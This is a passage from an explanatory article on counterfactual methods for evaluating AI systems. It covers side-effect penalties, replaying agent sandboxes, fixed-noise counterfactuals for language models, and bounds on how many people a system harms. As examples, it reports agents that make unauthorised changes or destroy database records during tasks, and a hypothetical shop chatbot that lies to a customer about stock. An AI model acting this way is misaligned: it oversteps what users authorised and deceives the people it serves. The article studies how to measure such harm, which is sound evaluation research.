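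Now suppose that the robot moves the vase to the right-hand shelf just before the tremor. The vase then breaks exactly when it would have survived without the move. It still breaks in half of all runs, so comparing averages shows no effect. Comparing the outcomes with and without the move under the same tremor shows that the move breaks the vase in half of the runs and saves it in the other half.

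| Comparison | Robot does nothing | Robot moves the vase | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run with starting state | Damage in 50% of runs | Damage in 50% of runs | Results of actual runs |
| Average breakage with and without the action | No difference | No difference | Separate distributions |
| Actual run with freshly sampled baseline | Damage in 25% of runs | Damage in 25% of runs | Separate distributions |
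| Actual run with baseline that shares the tremor | Damage in 0% of runs | Damage in 50% of runs | Joint distribution |

The freshly sampled baseline gives 25% in both cases because it multiplies two separate rates, and these are the same whether or not the robot moves the vase. An evaluator could calculate this figure from trials, but it is not the share of vases that the robot broke. If we know only that half of the vases break with the action and half without it, the share the robot broke could be anything from 0% to 50%.

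The appropriate comparison depends on its purpose. Moving the vase was not careless, because nobody could have known which shelf would fall. A designer who cares only about the number of broken vases has no reason to discourage it. But an insurer that compensates people for damage caused by robots would want to know that half of the owners lost a vase because a robot moved it.

### Averaging before or after the comparison

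Turner and colleagues' penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing and the sum runs over the reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total of reward i if the agent takes action a and then does whatever is best for that reward. Each Q is already an average over the chance events that may follow, and the absolute value comes after the averaging. The penalty therefore uses only separate distributions, which makes it interventional. If a reward function gives 1 for an intact vase after the tremor and 0 for a broken one, both Q-values are 0.5 and moving the vase incurs no penalty.

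Krakovna and colleagues' formulas compare two states that have already come about, even when they use attainable utility. If E stands for an average over chance events, the two approaches calculate

|E[V(s)] − E[V(s′)]| and E[|V(s) − V(s′)|].

For the moved vase, the left expression is 0. The right expression is 1 if the two runs share the same tremor, because the vase then always breaks in exactly one of them. It is 0.5 if the tremor is drawn separately for the baseline run.

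Relative reachability takes a maximum, and the state-by-state version of attainable utility takes an absolute difference. By Koch and Imai's theorem, these operations mean that both measures require counterfactual knowledge in a random world if the runs with and without the action share their chance events. If the baseline is freshly sampled instead, both measures require only interventional knowledge, but they then penalize the agent for bad luck.

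The choice of baseline affects how much of this problem remains. If the baseline is the starting state, which is fixed, the penalty depends only on what happens in the actual run. A stepwise baseline branches off from the actual previous state, so it includes every chance event up to that point. Only later events, such as a tremor that has not yet struck, can differ between the baseline and the actual run.

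### Rewards for keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) address randomness more directly in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They start from the idea that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same world, so they reward the agent for being able to complete a randomly chosen future task.

On its own, this reward would lead the agent to save the sushi in case a future task needed it. They prevent this by adding an imaginary reference agent, which starts the future task from the inaction baseline. The real agent receives the reward only once both have completed the task, so its expected value is

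E[γ^max(N, N′)],

where N and N′ are the numbers of steps the two agents need and γ is a number slightly below 1. The real agent gains nothing from preserving a task that would have been impossible by default.

The method compares the agent with one that did nothing from the start, because the stepwise baseline can fail even with simulated delayed effects. In one example, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so a stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door. Closing it is a desirable form of offsetting.

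In gridworld tests, an exact version of the method avoided both interference and side effects. An approximation that can handle larger worlds caused about one side effect per episode in the hardest world, while an agent without the method's reward caused three.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that the method gives no incentive to interfere in a deterministic world. In a random world, their formula multiplies the probabilities of N and N′, which treats the chance events affecting the two agents as independent. Their algorithm also samples the baseline state separately from the actual one.

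An appendix describes a case where this matters. A person walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. A future task requires the vase and takes no time. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both runs with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent guards the vase, the probability rises to 1 × 0.9 = 0.90, so the agent gains by interfering. If the person behaved the same way in both runs, the probability would be 0.90 whether or not the agent guarded the vase.

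Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare the agent's effects with "a specific counterfactual" instead of an average over all counterfactuals. They suggest conditioning on the random seed, the number a simulator uses to generate chance events, but say it is unclear how to do this outside simulations.

### Tests of language-model agents

Recent tests of language-model agents check for side effects in simulated offices and databases. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of changes the user has authorised. The test replays the agent's changes on a copy of the starting state and counts those that are neither on the list nor minor bookkeeping. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer may also comment on a linked internal ticket.

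Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of runs that achieved the user's goal included an unauthorised change. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where any change made before asking the user to clarify counted as unauthorised. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

In these simulated offices, nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Without the agent, the office would therefore have stayed in its starting state, and comparing the two outcomes doesn't require holding any chance events fixed. Evaluators can estimate the rate of unauthorised changes by running the agent, but that rate does not measure how much damage the changes did.

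*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) measured something closer to reachability. Small open-weight models were given tasks in nine kinds of database, each restored to the same known contents before every trial. Protected records counted as lost only if the database's own recovery tools could not bring them back. With default settings, permanent loss ranged from none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it deletes or empties a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. In more than half of the trials with losses, only a backup copy of one table was destroyed.

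*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies Turner and colleagues' penalty to overseeing language models. Several overseers score each proposed action, and the method penalises differences between these scores and those for a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The overseers score actions before they are carried out, so the penalty doesn't require a baseline run.

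The starting state is a worse baseline when other people and programs are also changing the world. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in AppWorld, a sandbox of simulated apps, where the world can change around the agent. The pass rates of 16 models fell by 38.2 percentage points when such hazards were present. The sushi problem would arise again in a side-effect test in this kind of world. A log could show who made each change, but not which of the other people's changes were reactions to the agent.

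### Can a sandbox replay the same chance events?

Evaluators could deal with a changing world by running the sandbox again without the agent's action but with the same chance events. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) ran an easier test of whether AppWorld reproduces a recorded run when the agent's code stays the same. Of 71 failed runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o, 42 produced the same printed output, database changes and test results when replayed with the declared settings. The number rose to 68 when Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator before each step.

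Most of the additional matches concerned only the printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. In four cases, however, the database contents differed.

A replay can pass every check and still differ in ways that matter later. Liu and Lu reproduced one run in two ways, and the copies agreed in their output, database contents and test results. But their random number generators had reached different points, so the copies stored different reset codes when they received the same password reset request. Aligning the generators removed the difference.

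A baseline run is harder to match because the agent acts differently in it. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) explain this difficulty for simulated epidemics in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. Most such simulations draw all their random numbers from a single generator. Once one run draws a number that the other does not, later numbers can be used for different purposes, so two runs with the same seed no longer have the same chance events. A purely beneficial vaccine can then appear to increase disease.

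For the same reason, it is not enough to replay an unchanged run exactly. *NetForge RL* (2026) presents a cyber-defence simulator that reproduces an episode bit for bit from its seed. But it uses one generator for all random actions in an episode, so a defender who acts differently may also face different chance events.

Klein and colleagues solve the problem by giving each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers, with a fixed place in the stream for each person and time step. In the vase example, the tremor would have its own stream and tip over the same shelf whatever the robot did. The simulator is then a structural causal model, and evaluators can hold its noise fixed to calculate the 50% directly.

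The result still depends on how the designer wrote the simulator. If the simulator randomly picks which shelf falls, moving the vase changes whether it breaks in every run. If it instead randomly picks whether the vase breaks, regardless of the shelf, the move never makes a difference. The vase breaks 50% of the time in both simulators, with or without the move, so trials with real vases and tremors could not show which simulator was right.

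Resetting the generator before every step, as Liu and Lu did, also stops an extra draw in one step from affecting the next. But it can change how the sandbox works. In one run with 20 logins, the resets produced the same access token every time instead of 20 different ones. In a follow-up test, logging out with the latest token also cancelled the earlier one, and an attempt to add a playlist failed, though it succeeded without the resets.

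Replaying recorded responses from the sandbox does not fully solve the problem either, because an agent that acts differently may make requests the original agent never made. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit rule for such requests.

Some evaluators compare averages instead. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores a deterministic sandbox to its exact state before a chosen action, replaces the action and lets the agent continue with fresh random choices. For comparison, it also repeats the original action from the same state, again with fresh random choices afterwards. The difference in success rates is the interventional effect of replacing the action in that state. It does not show whether the recorded run would have succeeded with the other action.

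## What can be rerun: the model, but not the person

After an incident, an evaluator can often rerun the AI system, but never the person it affected. Suppose the shop's chatbot falsely told Leila that only two items were left, and she bought one. If the shop kept the conversation, the model and its settings, an evaluator can restore the chatbot to the moment before the warning, change its instructions and see what it writes instead. The evaluator can't do the same with Leila, because she would remember her first visit if she went back to the shop.

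In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) state the general rule that a given person or case can go through each causal mechanism at most once. An antidote might reverse a drug's effects, but the patient could have developed a tolerance in the meantime, in which case testing her again is like testing a new patient.

Rerunning the system can still settle some questions about people. Suppose the lender wants to know whether an update to its debt adviser caused any defaults. It gives the old version the facts that 1,000 borrowers submitted to the new one, and the advice differs in only 80 cases. If the update could affect borrowers only through the advice, it made no difference to the other 920, who would have read the same advice without it. For the remaining 80, the lender knows what the old advice would have been but not what they would have done with it. If the advice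 had been a conversation, the lender could use the records only up to the first changed message, because nobody knows how the borrower would have replied to it.

This comparison assumes that the adviser always gives the same advice for the same facts. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and researchers disagree about how to work out what such a model would have written.

### Keeping the noise fixed

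A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one. At a temperature setting of zero, the sampler always picks the most probable token. This makes the model at least approximately deterministic, so running it on a different prompt shows what it would have written. The dispute is about higher temperatures, where the sampler picks at random.

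Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, independently proposed keeping the randomness fixed. Both use the Gumbel-max method, which picks a token in three steps:

1. Take the logarithm of each token's probability.
2. Add a separate random number to each, drawn from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution.
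3. Choose the token with the highest total.

This chooses each token with the probability the model assigned it. All the randomness is now in the numbers drawn in the second step, so the language model is a structural causal model with known equations. To find out what the model would have written after a change, we recalculate the probabilities and add the same random numbers.

Suppose the model can choose token A or token B, and the random numbers are 0.20 for A and 0.50 for B.

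| Probabilities of A and B | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% (actual) | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | A |
| 70% and 30% | −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 | A |
| 50% and 50% | −0.69 + 0.20 = −0.49 | −0.69 + 0.50 = −0.19 | B |

The choice can switch from A to B only if the change raises B's probability relative to A's. This property, called counterfactual stability, keeps the imagined text close to the actual one.

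Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every step, which takes little memory. Reusing the original seed is not enough, because if we change the tenth token, a generator restarted from the seed would use the first token's random numbers for the eleventh.

Ravfogel and colleagues instead infer the noise from a finished text. The token that appears in the text must have had the highest total, so they draw a value for that total, draw lower totals for the other tokens, and subtract the logarithms to recover the noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so the method gives a range of possible counterfactual texts.

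Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, write a story about a Captain Lyra, who ends up alone and full of regret. They changed her name to Maeve and reran the model. With new random noise, the plot diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but Maeve was eventually reunited with her lost love because the new name had changed the model's probabilities enough to change the ending.

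Ravfogel and colleagues edited an old model, GPT2-XL, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, and then worked out what the edited model would have written in place of 75 sentences that put the museum in Paris. It wrote Rome in 54.6% of cases and Paris in the rest. Other details also changed. For example, one sentence replaced the museum's founder, "Bernard le Gendre" in 1308, with "Pope Hadrian" in 1108. The edit changed text on unrelated subjects by about 10–15%. Fixed noise is useful here because it leaves every text unchanged if the edit does nothing, whereas with fresh noise even two identical models would write different texts.

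### Treating the sampler as pure chance

Beckers (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that none of this machinery is necessary. To find out what a model might have answered to another prompt, we can run it on that prompt. Each run gives one possible counterfactual answer, and many runs let us estimate their probabilities.

Beckers treats each token as truly random, with a probability that depends on all the text before it. If the prompt had been different, every later token would have followed different text, so the actual run gives no information about what those tokens would have been. He proves that the counterfactual distribution is therefore the same as the ordinary distribution of answers to the new prompt. For changes of prompt, the observational, interventional and counterfactual levels give the same probabilities, although they still correspond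 to different questions.

Beckers objects that holding the noise fixed makes the answer depend on irrelevant details. If a program seeds its random number generator with the time of day, what it "would have written" depends on when we imagine the prompt arriving. Programmers normally ignore such details when they describe what a random program does.

He also objects that the Gumbel-max method can change the probabilities for no good reason. In one of his examples, a model has three possible answers.

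| Answer | Actual prompt | New prompt | New prompt, given that the model actually gave the second answer (Gumbel-max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Second | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Third | 30% | 60% | 65% |

The model can't give the second answer to the new prompt, and Beckers sees no reason why having given that answer to the actual prompt should make the third answer more likely. Counterfactual stability doesn't require this increase either, and other methods that satisfy stability would give different numbers.

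Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other choices of noise are possible, and defend theirs as simple and well established in models of human choice. It also matches existing practice. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, already works this way.

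### A model that refuses half the time

Suppose a model refuses a request half the time, whether the prompt is blunt or polite, and its first token determines whether it refuses. It refused when the prompt was blunt. Would it have refused if the prompt had been polite?

With the Gumbel-max method, the answer is certainly yes. Both prompts give "refuse" and "comply" the same probabilities, so the same noise leads to the same choice. On Beckers's account, the model would have refused with 50% probability, whatever it did the first time. The table also shows a second case, with refusal rates of 60% and 40%. The formulas come from Corvelo Benz and colleagues.

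| Refusal rates (blunt, polite) | Noise | Refuses only if blunt | Refuses only if polite | Answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | Same | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50%, 50% | Fresh | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 60%, 40% | Same | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 60%, 40% | Fresh | 36% | 16% | 52% |

The third column minus the fourth always equals the difference between the refusal rates, and reruns of the two prompts can establish only that difference. The rest depends on how the outcomes of the two prompts combine, as with the share of students hurt by the study assistant. We could even imagine a sampler in which the same noise always produced opposite answers to the two prompts, so that every answer in the first case would be different.

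With only two possible tokens, the Gumbel-max method has the same effect as assuming monotonicity. Answers change in only one direction, and as few change as the two rates allow. An evaluator who reports the number of changed answers as the number of refusals that bluntness caused has therefore chosen the lowest possible number.

The disagreement is about whether the random draw is separate from the prompt. In the earlier coin-toss example, it made sense to keep the toss fixed because the coin would have landed the same way whichever side the player called. A computer's random number generator is similar, because the numbers it produces need not depend on the prompt. This supports keeping the noise fixed for questions about a particular run with recorded noise. But two samplers can give every token the same probability and still give different counterfactual outputs, and most people would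 say they were running the same model. Beckers's account is therefore better for claims about the model in general.

| Question | Suitable method | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| How often would the model refuse the other prompt? | Fresh runs | Sending prompts |
| What might it have answered, if sampling is pure chance? | Fresh runs | Sending prompts |
| What would this run have produced with the same noise? | Saved noise | Token probabilities, control of the sampler and saved generator states |
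| What might an edited model have written instead of this text? | Inferred noise | Token probabilities from both versions |

Outside evaluators can usually send prompts to a commercial model but can't control its sampler, so the last two questions are mainly for developers and people who study open-weight models.

A common way to explain a model's behaviour is to find a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different answer. Fixed noise is also a poor choice for this purpose. Beckers gives the example of a model that is equally likely to give any of 1,000 answers to either of two prompts. Counterfactual stability implies that the model would certainly have given the same answer to the other prompt, whereas fresh runs would give that answer only 0.1% of the time.

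*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the token that actually appeared. That token may no longer mean the same thing. If an agent chose option "B" from a menu and we reorder the menu, fixed noise favours "B" again, although "B" is now a different option.

### Comparing models under shared noise

Corvelo Benz and colleagues compare models by using the Gumbel-max method to give each one the same noise. Two identical models then always give the same answers. With separate noise, one of them may look better by luck until the evaluator has collected many answers.

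Shared noise doesn't change the expected difference between two models' average scores, but it can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate that difference. When Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were compared on college computer science questions, shared noise gave an equally accurate estimate with 40% fewer samples. The reduction was as high as 75% for more similar models and almost disappeared for very different ones.

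It can also change a ranking. Leaderboards often count how frequently one model's answer beats another's, and this win rate depends on the joint distribution of the two answers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with a better and a worse answer. These are the chances that each model gives the better answer:

| Model | First question | Second question | Average win rate, separate noise | Average win rate, shared noise |
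|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% (last) | 5.3% (first) |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% (second) | 2.3% (last) |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% (first) | 3.0% (second) |

More runs would not resolve the disagreement, because these are the exact long-run rates. But the evaluator could subtract each model's losses from its wins. By the paper's formulas, this difference is the same under either kind of noise, and it ranks model 1 first.

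The effect was smaller in practice when GPT-4o judged six Llama models' answers to 500 questions. An 8-billion-parameter model tied for first place with a compressed version of itself when the models used separate noise, but came first alone when they shared noise.

### Rerunning a model from the middle

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. To measure how much a sentence in it matters, evaluators can restore the text before that sentence and let the model continue many times. They then compare the final answers from runs where the model writes something different with those from runs where it keeps the original sentence. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that, in two small reasoning models, sentences in which the model planned or managed uncertainty mattered more than those in which it calculated or recalled facts.

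Replacing a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model may express the same idea again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore counts how many times researchers have to intervene before the idea stops reappearing. It measures the idea's importance by comparing the original answers with answers from chains of thought that never contain the idea.

Both papers call their measures "counterfactual importance", but each measure compares two distributions of answers. If a sentence raises the rate of correct answers from 50% to 80%, its average effect at that point in the text is 30 percentage points. If one run contained the sentence and reached the correct answer, the chance that it would have failed without the sentence is 50% on Beckers's account. It would be 37.5% (30/80) if the noise were such that removing the sentence changed as few answers as possible.

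Researchers can also change a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that studies of this kind should state which causal level their claims reach. They use refusal as an example:

- **Observational:** certain activations predict whether the model will refuse.
- **Interventional:** changing those activations changes how often it refuses a set of test prompts.
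- **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a particular change would have made it refuse.

They find that researchers often make claims at a higher level than their evidence supports. For example, removing a group of components may change a model's behaviour on the test prompts, but this doesn't show that those components are the only mechanism behind the behaviour.

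Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without "controlled supervision". That seems too pessimistic for a deterministic model, because researchers can restore the prompt, change the activations and see whether the model refuses. The result holds only for that prompt, and if the model samples its answers, researchers again have to choose between fixed and fresh noise.

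### Recording what people were about to do

Evaluators can learn more about a person than an ordinary trial allows, even though they can't rerun her. In the earlier diet example, experimenters recorded what each person was about to choose before assigning diets at random. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl introduced this procedure, called counterfactual randomisation, in 2015.

The company with the study assistant could ask each student whether she plans to use it, and then give it to a random half of those who say yes and a random half of those who say no. With the figures used earlier for the trial and usage logs, it would find these pass rates:

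| Student's plan | Share of students | With the assistant | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it | 50% | 76% | 70% | +6 points |
| Decline it | 50% | 64% | 50% | +14 points |
| All students | 100% | 70% | 60% | +10 points |

The first row gives the effect on the treated without the earlier subtraction, and the procedure works with any number of options. The company also learns that the assistant would most help the students who don't plan to use it.

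But this still doesn't show how many students the assistant hurts. The share could be anywhere from 0% to 24% among those who planned to use it, and from 0% to 36% among those who planned to decline it. For all students together, the range is 0% to 30%, as in the original trial.

The procedure assumes that recording a plan doesn't change the plan or the outcome. A student might decide to use the assistant because someone asked her about it, or do worse because she was refused something she wanted. The company could avoid asking by logging clicks on the assistant's button and letting a random half through, but students turned away might use a rival product.

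### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Raghavan and Bareinboim give an exact test for whether any experiment could sample a combination of outcomes from the same people. We list the outcomes we want and everything that influences them, and note the conditions under which each must occur. If any variable appears under two different conditions, the experiment is impossible, because each person goes through each mechanism only once. Otherwise it is possible in principle, given enough control over each mechanism's inputs.

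The effect on the treated requires a student's own plan and her exam result under the assigned option. An experiment can sample these together because it needs only one value of each. The share of students hurt by the assistant requires each student's result both with and without it, and no experiment can sample those two results together. The probability of necessity has the same problem. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), which describes a method for choosing the most informative experiments, lists the share hurt as something researchers can assume but not measure.

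The test allows some experiments that seem impossible at first. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine a college where two models read each applicant's CV, one to decide on admission and the other on scholarships. The college wants to know how often an applicant would be admitted under a name associated with one race but refused a scholarship under a name associated with another. It can measure this by changing the name on the CV separately for each model, because the two decisions come from separate mechanisms.

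They simulated training 1,000 pairs of models with a fairness penalty based on this kind of data, and nearly all met the college's standard. About half failed when the penalty was based on ordinary interventional data instead. If both models are deterministic programs, the college can also run each one on both versions, since the once-only rule applies to people, not software.

In another of their examples, auditors suspect that an AI system issues more speeding tickets to red cars. Assigning drivers red cars at random would not settle this, because other road users may react to the colour and affect the car's speed. The auditors can instead take recorded video of a blue car and recolour the car red. The system then processes footage of a red car moving at the blue car's speed, which isolates the direct effect of colour. This works only if the system gets its information about colour entirely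 from the pixels they edit.

People's plans can also help them make better choices. In a third example, a social media user wants to stay within a daily time limit, and the platform exploits her moods. These are the results of a simulation:

| How she decides between phone and computer | Days within her limit |
|---|---|
| Follows her inclination | 65% |
| Uses whichever device works better on average | 70% |
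| Notes her inclination, then uses what works best for people with that inclination | 75% |
| Also logs in on a random device first to see which advert appears | 80% |

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats strategies like the last two as a separate kind of policy because they use an agent's intended action as information. The simulated gains depend on the platform's behaviour, so they don't show how much a real user would benefit.

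Yang and Bareinboim define two new classes of causal model whose assumptions counterfactual randomisation can test. But Park and Lee note that an experiment possible in principle may not be possible in practice. An evaluator who can neither separate the inputs to two mechanisms nor learn people's plans in advance can run only an ordinary trial.

### Simulated users

Developers sometimes test an AI system on simulated users, such as language models that play customers. Evaluators can rerun a simulated user as often as they like. They could restore a simulated Leila, let her shop with and without the chatbot, and record both decisions. Within the simulation, they would know exactly how many customers the chatbot won over or put off.

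They can learn little from this about how many real customers it won over or put off. Simulators based on models A and B of the study assistant would both match the trial but give different estimates of how many students the assistant hurts.

If the simulated customers are language models that choose at random, even a single simulator gives different answers depending on whether the runs with and without the chatbot use the same random noise. Suppose each customer has a 50% chance of buying after talking to the chatbot and a 40% chance without it, and the first token it generates determines its decision. With the same noise in both runs, the chatbot wins over 10% of customers and puts off nobody. With fresh noise in each run, it wins over 30% (0.5 × 0.6) and puts off 20% (0.5 × 0.4).

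Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent 114 people, with details such as age, sex, occupation and income. The men and women had the same median income, but when the researchers changed each person's sex and reran the model with the same sampling noise, most incomes stayed the same or changed in men's favour. They present this as a finding about how the model represents the world, and warn that its counterfactuals may not match the way people understand cause and effect.

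Simulated users are more useful for questions about the AI system. Running the shop's chatbot with thousands of simulated customers could show how often it lies about stock and which kinds of reply lead it to lie, though real customers may reply differently. Evaluators can also use simulated customers to check a statistical method, because they know the true share who were hurt and can see whether the method's estimate is close to it or its range includes it. A trial can test a simulator's prediction of the average effect on real customers, but no trial can test its prediction of how many of them the chatbot put off.

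## Bounds and assumptions when the data do not fix the answer

When the data don't determine what share of people a system hurts, an evaluator can still calculate the smallest and largest shares consistent with the data. For the study assistant, these were 0% and 30%, and both come from a simple counting argument.

The assistant hurts a student if she belongs to two groups at once: students who would fail with it and students who would pass without it. The trial shows that these groups make up 30% and 60% of all students. Their overlap can't be larger than the smaller group, so the assistant hurts at most 30%. The groups have to overlap only if their sizes add up to more than 100%. Here they add up to 90%, so the overlap may be empty. In general,

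max{0, P(Y(1) = 0) + P(Y(0) = 1) − 1} ≤ share hurt ≤ min{P(Y(1) = 0), P(Y(0) = 1)}.

Statisticians call these bounds sharp, which means nobody can narrow them without more data or a further assumption. Models A and B fit the trial and reach the two limits. The ranges for Ruth's default and for unfair treatment in the test-score example come from the same kind of argument. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves that a single formula gives sharp bounds on such quantities for any number of treatments and outcomes, using data from a trial and records of people's own choices.

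### Splitting users into groups

Recorded characteristics can narrow the range. Suppose the company splits the students in its trial into two equal halves, those without and those with a part-time job, and finds these results:

| Group | Pass with the assistant | Pass without it | Share hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job | 90% | 50% | 0% to 10% |
| Job | 50% | 70% | 20% to 50% |
| All students | 70% | 60% | 10% to 30% |

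The overall pass rates are the same as before. But among students with jobs, 50% would fail with the assistant and 70% would pass without it. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of this half must be students who would fail with the assistant and pass without it. Averaging the two halves raises the lower limit for all students from 0% to 10%.

The upper limit stays at 30% in this example, but another split could lower it. Suppose half of the students passed 50% of the time with the assistant and 30% without it, and the other half passed 90% of the time either way. The upper limits for the two halves would be 30% and 10%, so the assistant would hurt at most 20% of all students.

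For outcomes with several ordered grades, *Treatment Effects on Ordinal Outcomes* (2015) proves that averaging bounds over groups never widens the range. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, used recorded characteristics in the same way to narrow the bounds on the probability of necessity. However, *Adding covariates to bounds* (2025) gives examples of causal graphs in which the averaged bounds are valid but wider than necessary.

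Smaller groups also give noisier results. In a group of twenty students, chance alone can make the assistant look harmful. The formula for the lower limit replaces negative values with zero, so these errors don't cancel out when we average over many groups. As a result, the estimated limit tends to be too high. Kallus designed an estimation method that still gives valid, though cautious, bounds when most of the statistical models it uses are wrong.

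### Adding records of what people choose

People's choices can reveal something about how they would respond to a treatment. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) start with a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. These results are consistent with a drug that affects no one, or with one that saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. If everyone survives when patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug, it must affect some of them, because otherwise 10% would die whatever they chose.

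Their main example is a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it. By the counting argument, between 0% and 21% of men would be killed by the drug but survive without it. The results for women are almost identical. A survey then finds that 70% of men choose to take the drug, and that the survival rate is 70% both among men who take it and among men who don't.

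When men can choose, 70% survive, but only 49% would survive if all of them took the drug. Giving it to everyone changes the treatment only of men who would have avoided it, so at least 21% of all men must be avoiders whom the drug would kill. This raises the lower limit on the share of men the drug would kill from 0 to 21%. The upper limit is also 21%, so the share is exactly 21%.

We can find the missing survival rates by subtraction, as with the study assistant's usage logs. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. The survival rate in the trial's drug arm is also 49%, so none of the men who avoid the drug would survive if they took it.

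| Group | Share of that sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Killed by the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose it | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Men who avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Women who choose it | 70% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Women who avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% | 0% |

The drug would kill 0.3 × 70% = 21% of men and no women, although the trial could not tell the sexes apart.

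Combining the two sources can rule out shares that each source allows on its own. For men, the survey alone allows any share from 0% to 42%, and the trial alone allows 0% to 21%, but no population with a share of zero fits both sets of data. Tian and Pearl derive the combined bounds using the kind of computer search described earlier for fairness. They divide people into eight types, defined by what they would choose and how they would fare with and without the treatment.

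Real data will rarely give a single number, since this happens only in very special cases, as Dawid and Senn (2023) note in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. This case is special because every man who avoids the drug would certainly die with it, and every man who chooses it would certainly die without it, as Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) explain in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*. Kallus requires the same kind of certainty within recorded groups, and here the groups are choosers and avoiders.

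Small errors can also change the example's result. With 1,000 men in each arm, the 95% margin of error on the 49% survival rate is about three points. If the true rate were 52%, the share killed would be between 18% and 21%. If it were 46%, the calculated survival rate for avoiders with the drug would be −10%, which is impossible.

An impossible result like this can also mean that the trial and the records don't belong together. The method makes two main demands on the records:

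- They must describe the same population as the trial. A survey of long-term patients can't be combined with a trial of new ones.
- Each person must respond to the treatment in the same way whether she chose it or a researcher assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely assume this, because taking part in a trial can change patients' fears and expectations.

If the company updated its study assistant after the trial, for example, later usage logs would record a different treatment. But the people who choose the treatment don't have to resemble those who avoid it. The method relies on differences between them, and if their choices were unrelated to how they would respond, the records would not narrow the range.

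### Assumptions that give a single number

An evaluator who wants one number usually has to assume something about how each person's possible outcomes are related. The following assumptions all fit the data from the study-assistant trial before the company splits students into groups.

| Assumption | What it says about students | Share hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | The assistant never turns a pass into a fail | 0% |
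| Correlation of 0.5 | Students who would pass without the assistant are considerably more likely to pass with it | About 7% |
| Independence | Whether a student would pass without the assistant says nothing about whether she would pass with it | 18% |

**Monotonicity** is the easiest of these to refute. It fails if any group does worse on average with the assistant, as students with jobs do. Tian and Pearl also give a test that uses records. If the treatment never hurts anyone, the success rate when people choose for themselves must lie between the rate when nobody has the treatment and the rate when everybody does. In the drug example, 70% of men survive when free to choose, which is above both 21% and 49%, so monotonicity is false. The rate for women is about 40%, which passes the test. Passing doesn't confirm the assumption, because populations in which the drug kills some people can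 pass too.

Assuming **independence** between a student's results with and without the assistant, the assistant hurts 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of students. This assumption is implausible for students, since diligence and prior knowledge help people pass either way. It is more plausible for a language model that draws fresh random numbers for each answer. Independence is consistent with any two pass rates, but data on students' characteristics can rule it out. Suppose half of the students always pass, while the others pass 40% of the time with the assistant and 20% without it. The assistant could then hurt at most 20% of the second half, or 10% of all students, which rules out 18%.

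**A chosen correlation** lies between these cases or beyond them. Wu and Wang explain that, with a pass-or-fail outcome, the two pass rates and a correlation are enough to determine the joint distribution. In this trial,

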